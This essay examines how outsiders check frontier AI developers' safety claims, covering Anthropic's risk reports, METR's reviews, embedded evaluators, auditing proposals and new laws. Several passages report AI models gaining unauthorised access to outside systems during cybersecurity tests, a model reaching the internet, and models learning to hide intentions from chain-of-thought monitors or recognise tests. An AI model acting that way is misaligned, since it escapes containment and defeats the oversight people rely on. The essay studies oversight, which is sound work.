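Anthropic's sixth claim is that its safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model has the wrong aims almost everywhere and nobody knows. Its third claim, that no such model exists, therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it. It considers hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and also given its alignment assessment of the new ones. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with adversarially designed training processes, and also given its analysis of how it trained the new models.

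None of the four reasons reaches "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Each reason can be treated as a factor *r* that reduces the odds of hidden misalignment:

final odds = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting odds are even and each of the four reasons divides them by three. If the reasons are independent, the final odds are 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four rest on the same evidence, it counts only once and the probability is 25%. Anthropic's reasons probably overlap somewhat, since a test that misses a problem in one model can miss the same problem in earlier models.

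The seventh claim is the hardest for an outsider to check, because a list of threats doesn't show which ones its writers overlooked. Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses: its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise a test) might be more common than it thinks.

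Anthropic raised its overall misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in this report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic was sensible to allow for the possibility that its arguments were wrong. But if the written argument pointed to one rating and the company chose another, readers can't tell from the argument alone how Anthropic judges risk.

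Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft, which took 24 minutes. The review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It said that some evaluations had leaked into training data, that Anthropic had redacted an important incident it could have described in general terms, and that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not expand the report to address them. The review was useful because it compared the draft with internal records, which readers of the public version could not do, but it was not an independent check, because the model was assessing its own maker's claims about it.

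### Safety cases at OpenAI, and the other developers

OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk a system poses. Other industries with dangerous products already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The document covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and warned that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

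Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company was putting this into practice. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Reviewing models before staff use them is better than waiting for the launch because a model with access to company systems, unlike an airliner still in the factory, can do harm before any customer sees it. But OpenAI still decides whether its own safety case is good enough.

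Google DeepMind publishes model cards, similar to system cards, and a Frontier Safety Framework that has addressed the risk of deceptive models since February 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework from the same month set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for misalignment. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month. xAI's risk framework at the time allowed the release of models that lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A company that set its limit at one case in a hundred could fail a model that xAI would have passed on the same results.

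METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the one attempt by outsiders to examine several developers together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of whether AI agents working inside these companies might operate outside the companies' control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and see non-public evidence, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR made public, but none had editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

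### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also assessed OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. But its reviews of Anthropic are the longest series in which an outsider has examined one developer's written argument about risk. The terms of those reviews have varied considerably.

| Review | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, an internal review, written and spoken answers from staff | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
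| May 2026, automated research | Non-public material supplied for this review and an earlier one | METR published both its original review and an updated one |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| 5 November 2026, speed of AI research | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

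In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. It considered the redactions in Anthropic's public report reasonable, and only those about the computing power behind the models and the differences between them affected its judgement. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power.

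METR had also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, so the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

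Anthropic revised parts of the report and, according to Bowman and colleagues, changed its training to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. There is no sign that anyone lied. An outsider had asked what a reassuring answer was based on, which nobody at Boeing's oversight office did when the redesigned MCAS needed a new analysis.

METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen what the company had written. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The number of significant issues in its review fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic corrected its report. The remaining issues were that a model might hide bad aims without ever writing them down, that the alignment tests might be less reliable than Anthropic thought if models recognised them, and that the company had not explained how hard some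 kinds of sabotage would be. METR also gave little weight to trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had planted in a model, because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger. It still thought the overall evidence was strong enough, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

Anthropic sent METR an unredacted report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions so that readers could compare its opinion before and after the revision.

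In May METR (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had not considered that AI might speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it.

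Small surveys are weak evidence that something is rare. If all 20 people surveyed say that a model cannot replace a researcher, up to about 14% of staff could still disagree (the upper end of a one-sided 95% range). One miscounted answer would not change that figure much, but an independent reader of the raw responses could easily spot it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had judged only by the report. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version. METR still found in its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

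METR's review of the August report was similarly mixed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

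The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. This reason will weaken as models become more capable. The agreement is also less reassuring to the public than it sounds, because Anthropic claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, while METR relied largely on the models being unable to do enough damage if that claim was wrong.

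Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which was critical, but did not. The veto power still mattered because readers could not have known about a review the company had blocked.

### The redacted evidence of November 2026

METR had far more information for the two documents it published on 5 November, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speedup matters for alignment because models that help build their successors could leave people less time to test each one.

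METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted how close that guess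 was to two. Merck's report of the VIGOR trial had similarly presented heart attacks in a form that was accurate but hard to interpret correctly.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

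Anthropic had a serious reason for withholding the evidence. If AI research is moving too fast, publishing a detailed account of how to speed it up could make the problem worse. But METR also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts would have been especially useful here, but no other group could see the data.

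Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, anticipated the problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. May's review partly supports her view, since METR could say that the survey was poor evidence but needed other evidence to judge the risk.

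The four reviews in the table suggest that wider access does not necessarily make an assessment more open. METR's lightest review was published without redactions, while its most thorough one had most of its best evidence redacted. This is partly expected, because reviewers with wider access see more confidential material that they have to leave out.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies did, and compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's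 staff.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis, which improves on the terms METR had agreed to earlier for the misalignment review. However, the redactions three weeks later showed that an evaluator can be free to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it.

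A resident examiner at a large American bank works for a government agency, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can rely on the agency's power to order changes. METR's staff have no such authority and are at Anthropic because the company invited them. METR is more open, however, since it publishes at least its conclusions, while bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential.

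In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article written before the October terms, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

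The objection about authority is hard to answer, and the October terms did not remove it. The objection about closeness is less conclusive. METR said publicly that one Anthropic report did not support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate. Boeing's representatives never made such public criticisms of the MAX. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk each time, and it may well have been right. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR told Anthropic that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

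OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover private discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods and the timing of publication. Using several assessors reduces the damage if one is careless or too friendly. But METR now works inside both companies, so its mistakes could affect the public's view of both.

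### What the developers had missed

Developers have also been wrong about whether their own safeguards were in place. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic, had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

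Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, as The Next Web described. To look for misuse, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of every conversation in the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards, and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, but wrote that finding it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

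The company had published its February Risk Report while the gap was still open and had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. METR's criticism of the staff survey could not have exposed this error, because a reviewer checking an argument step by step will seldom find a danger left out of it.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outsider's tip about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had reached customer data or copied a model.

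Anthropic also discovered a mistake in its own search for incidents while preparing for an outside review. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR discovered a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

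The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is far better evidence than the first search, whose scope had depended on the company's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, because those beliefs were part of what had gone wrong. The wider search still relies on an Anthropic model to recognise misconduct by Anthropic models, so having outsiders check a sample would strengthen the evidence.

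Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. It had written to Congress that they were best understood as the result of a faulty test set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from that letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. A faulty set-up may explain how an incident became possible without settling what the incident reveals about the model. Anthropic had given Congress its view of what the incidents showed about the model before it published its alignment assessment.

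OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that controls meant to isolate its internal cybersecurity tests had failed, and that the tests had affected systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its own report in August 2026. The next month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

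Some problems have persisted after a company learned of them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists considerable grading pressure on the models' chain of thought among the disclosures in Anthropic's August report. METR's questions had uncovered the same issue a year earlier.

Nearly all of these errors are public because the companies themselves reported them, and Anthropic has reported the most. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting known failures would therefore make the most open developer look the most careless, and would favor a company that had searched fewer transcripts or withheld the results.

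## Who should check AI developers' claims, and with what powers

Outsiders know about Anthropic's mistakes mainly because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. People who think this is not enough disagree about who should look for mistakes, who should pay for it, and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release. Many of them draw on older industries. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside used the Challenger accident to argue that a capable organisation can cause a disaster without malice. More recent proposals are more specific about who would hold which powers.

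### Private auditors under public supervision

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check the safety claims of the leading AI companies, with access to confidential information and under government supervision. It draws two lessons from the 737 MAX. Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose designs they judged, so auditors must come from outside the company. The FAA was short of experts, so the government should not do all the checking itself. The government would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and penalise negligent ones, much as a public board in the United States oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

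The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because tests of a public product reveal little about a more capable model that only staff can use. They would also rate how much confidence an audit deserves on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What auditors could examine | What they could detect | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
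|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system's answers, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Samples of training records, unredacted safety cases, staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026 |
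| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, training data, any process or decision | Subtler errors and some deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Determined deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers (those within about a year of the most capable systems) and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's staff inside Anthropic now have much wider access, but it falls short of AAL-3, which would give auditors authority to examine any area of concern. Brundage and colleagues assumed heavy investment when they gave dates for the top two levels, and they called those dates uncertain even with that investment.

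The main objection is that a company that pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next year. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed the danger of auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI, where there would be only a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay the auditors, but Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from the plan.

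Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers pay for and a government agency supervises. A single company could not easily replace such a body with a more lenient one, but the companies together might still want it to be lenient.

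### An experiment on who chooses the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified auditor, who measured their waste water and air emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for work that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

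The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system. For those factories, they also chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

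Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. Those factories also risked the heaviest penalties from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could cut off a factory's electricity.

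These results are strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. They do not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since re-checks do little if a factory can still hire an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the work. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

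AI differs from the Gujarat case in two ways. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, enough to assign at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of organisations. The engineers in Gujarat could also repeat an auditor's measurement at the same outlet, while researchers have no agreed way to measure alignment. A second team could still repeat some of an evaluator's tests and read the same internal records.

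Re-checking 20% of the work would not be enough, however. If each false report has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance that someone re-checks at least one of *n* false reports is:

1 − 0.8^*n*

If a regulator re-checks a random 20% of readings and reviews, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, but an AI evaluator who writes one misleading review a year has a 20% chance. To make a re-check as likely for the evaluator, the regulator would have to re-check most AI reviews, which is more feasible than it sounds because there are so few.

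### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over METR

Embedded evaluators resemble the FAA's authorised representatives, except that the company does not employ them and they have no official power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents them as a way for outsiders to judge confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

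Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one partner, but it has a commercial interest in the reputation of Anthropic's models.

The sharpest dispute is over METR, which the newsletter writer Gyges argued is too close to Anthropic and too weak to check it. In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long supported work on AI risk. These criticisms can imply opposite biases, since an evaluator with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, while one who already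 fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger.

METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. It also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Unlike most financial auditors, it therefore meets one of the conditions in the Gujarat experiment.

But METR depends on companies in other ways. They let it use their models for free, and it needs their permission to examine unreleased models or internal records. According to its list of past assessments, METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies, but it could assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement because anyone could download them. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need access to a company's next model may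 feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the company.

METR has acknowledged a mild form of this problem. In its report on four developers in early 2026, METR wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its process and some of its judgement calls, although it stood by its conclusions. Refusing a company's money therefore does not remove the pressure on an evaluator. The admission also gives readers a reason to trust METR, since an evaluator trying to please the companies would have had little reason to publish it.

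METR's defenders can also point to the critical reviews it has published. Its new terms with Anthropic make it harder for the company to silence METR. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

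None of this stops Anthropic from withdrawing METR's access. A law could prevent that by requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators and letting a public body choose which ones. Justifying such a law would not require proof that METR is biased, because an honest evaluator would also benefit from knowing that it could not lose access over a critical report. The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence, and a law cannot quickly produce expertise or better tests.

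### Government approval before release

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered a drug-style approval system for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under such a system, a regulator could set the standard in advance and refuse a model whose developer had not shown it was safe. Uncertainty would then count against release, just as Thiokol's engineers needed it to count against launch on the night before Challenger flew.

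Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that regulators could simply copy the drug system. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can change a model through further training or by connecting it to new software, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Drug trials also measure harm to the people who take the drug, whereas some possible harms from AI could spread to people who never used the model and are so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better tests could eventually overcome some of these problems.

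*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to the idea and proposes that governments approve the largest AI projects before training and again before deployment. Approval before training partly answers the objection that a model used inside a company can do harm before its release. But the paper also makes seven recommendations for governments and others to act on before approval begins, so even a supporter did not think a regulator could start at once.

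Staffing is another objection. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its US counterpart has substantially fewer resources. The FAA's much larger certification branch still delegated most of its work. An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, so government approval would not remove the need for auditors. Auditors could gather the evidence, and the regulator could decide whether it is good enough. The regulator would still need enough experts to recognise a poor audit, as the FAA's experience with MCAS showed.

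### Markets, insurance and liability

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew a very different lesson from the MAX. It argues that people want different amounts of safety, and that companies would work harder to earn their trust if the government did not reassure everyone. When buyers discovered lead paint on toys imported from China, suppliers asked for more regulation instead of selling safer toys at higher prices, which let customers stop thinking about differences in safety. In this view, delegation to Boeing was closer to having no regulation than the public realised, but Boeing avoided the suspicion that an openly unregulated company would have faced.

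If customers treat a limited AI audit as a guarantee, they may become less careful although the model is no safer. There is evidence that private certification can work. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year, and many companies pay for it because customers want it. But Brundage and colleagues found that governments have often had to require certification before every manufacturer took part. Relying on customer demand also assumes that the people who choose a product bear its risks. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose to take part in the OpenAI tests that affected its systems.

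Liability can protect people who are not customers, because a court can order a developer to pay anyone its model harms. A company cannot pay more than it has, however, so the cost it expects from an accident is at most:

probability of the accident × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

If a company with $500 billion in assets risks causing $5 trillion in damage, it has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the harm. It may also not have to pay until years after the sales, as happened with Vioxx.

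Insurers might charge careless developers more, but some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they cannot estimate it. Brundage and colleagues hope audits would give insurers the data they need. Insurance would then depend on good audits, so it could not replace them. Markets and courts are therefore better suited to frequent, limited harms, such as a model that deletes customers' files, than to a catastrophe that nobody could pay for.

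### The law in late 2026

US state laws now require large AI developers to disclose more, but not to get a model approved before releasing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would not cover every claim by a developer who sincerely misjudged its model. Sincere misjudgement was an important part of the Challenger and Vioxx cases.

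SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. An AI engineer in another department who notices a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. US aviation law is broader and protects employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

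New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. How useful they are will depend partly on the standard the auditors apply. Brundage and colleagues point out that confirming a trivial safety claim is worth little, and Cotra's complaint about vague claims also applies.

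The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Signatories agree to independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. That condition could excuse many companies while evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. They also judged that the code covers unintended model behaviour more fully than the California and New York laws. Under the act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other AI regulator in these countries has powers as close to the FAA's, but the Commission does not approve models before they go on sale.

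In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is close to what embedded evaluators already do, but the pledge lacks the force of a law like Illinois's.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control, for example by imposing costs that smaller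 competitors cannot afford. The Cato Institute makes a similar point with its story about toys.

Anthropic has given critics some grounds for suspicion. It shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that would have overridden much state law on AI. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, objected that it seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that it had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version.

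The charge of capture fits that draft better than it fits the November plan. A power to block training and a compulsory wait would first restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. But lawmakers would still have to decide which companies the rules cover and how much evidence the government needs before acting. Companies that help write those details could weaken a power they publicly support.

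### Registered tests and accident investigators

Registering tests in advance is a safeguard from the older industries that has received less attention in AI. A developer can run many tests on many versions of a model and then emphasise the most reassuring results. Registration would require it to record beforehand which tests it would run, on which version, and what result would count as a failure. Publishing the tests could spoil them, because the questions might end up in a model's training data, but the developer could leave a sealed copy with an outside body. Safety frameworks already fix some thresholds in advance, but developers can change them. Anthropic, for example, has removed an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

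AI also lacks an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board can demand evidence after a crash, and because it does not approve aircraft, it is free to criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. METR has investigated AI incidents, but it depends on developers to cooperate. Incident reports under the California and New York laws should give governments earlier warning, but neither law creates an independent investigator of this kind.

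| Safeguard in an older industry | Nearest counterpart in AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs: approval before sale | Government approval before release | Absent |
| Drugs: registration of trials and their main outcomes | Registration of safety tests and failing results before the tests begin | Absent |
| Drugs: duty to post trial results | Published frameworks and summaries of risk assessments under SB 53 | In force in California, but without a duty to publish full results |
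| Drugs: studies the FDA can order after approval | External evaluations after release under the EU code | In force for companies that signed and can find an evaluator |
| Drugs: release of full trial reports | Confidential evidence shown to chosen evaluators | Promised by some companies; full public release absent |
| Aviation: FAA approval of each new authorised representative | Public accreditation of AI auditors | Absent, though Brundage and colleagues propose it |
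| Aviation: FAA review of assumptions before it delegates critical findings | Government review of a developer's main safety assumptions | Absent as a condition of release |
| Aviation: duty to tell the FAA about hazards | Reports of critical safety incidents | In force in California; due in New York in January 2027 |
| Aviation: whistleblower protection | Protection for staff who handle serious risks under SB 53 | In force in California |
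| Aviation: expert panel with access to Boeing's records | Annual independent audits in Illinois | Promised in law from 2028 |
| Aviation: independent accident investigation | Investigations by METR with developers' cooperation | Absent as a legal power |
| Spaceflight: technical authorities funded separately from the programmes they check | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised by the companies and under way, but not required by US law |
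| Spaceflight: formal dissent that can reach NASA's administrator | Anonymous internal reporting under SB 53 | In force in California |

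## What an outside check of alignment can and cannot establish

The safeguards in older industries mostly give outsiders a right to see evidence or to act on it. How much such rights would help with AI depends on what the evidence can show. An auditor with all the powers of the FAA and the FDA could still fail to find out whether a model is aligned if the developer's tests and records don't show it.

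### Checking records and predicting behaviour

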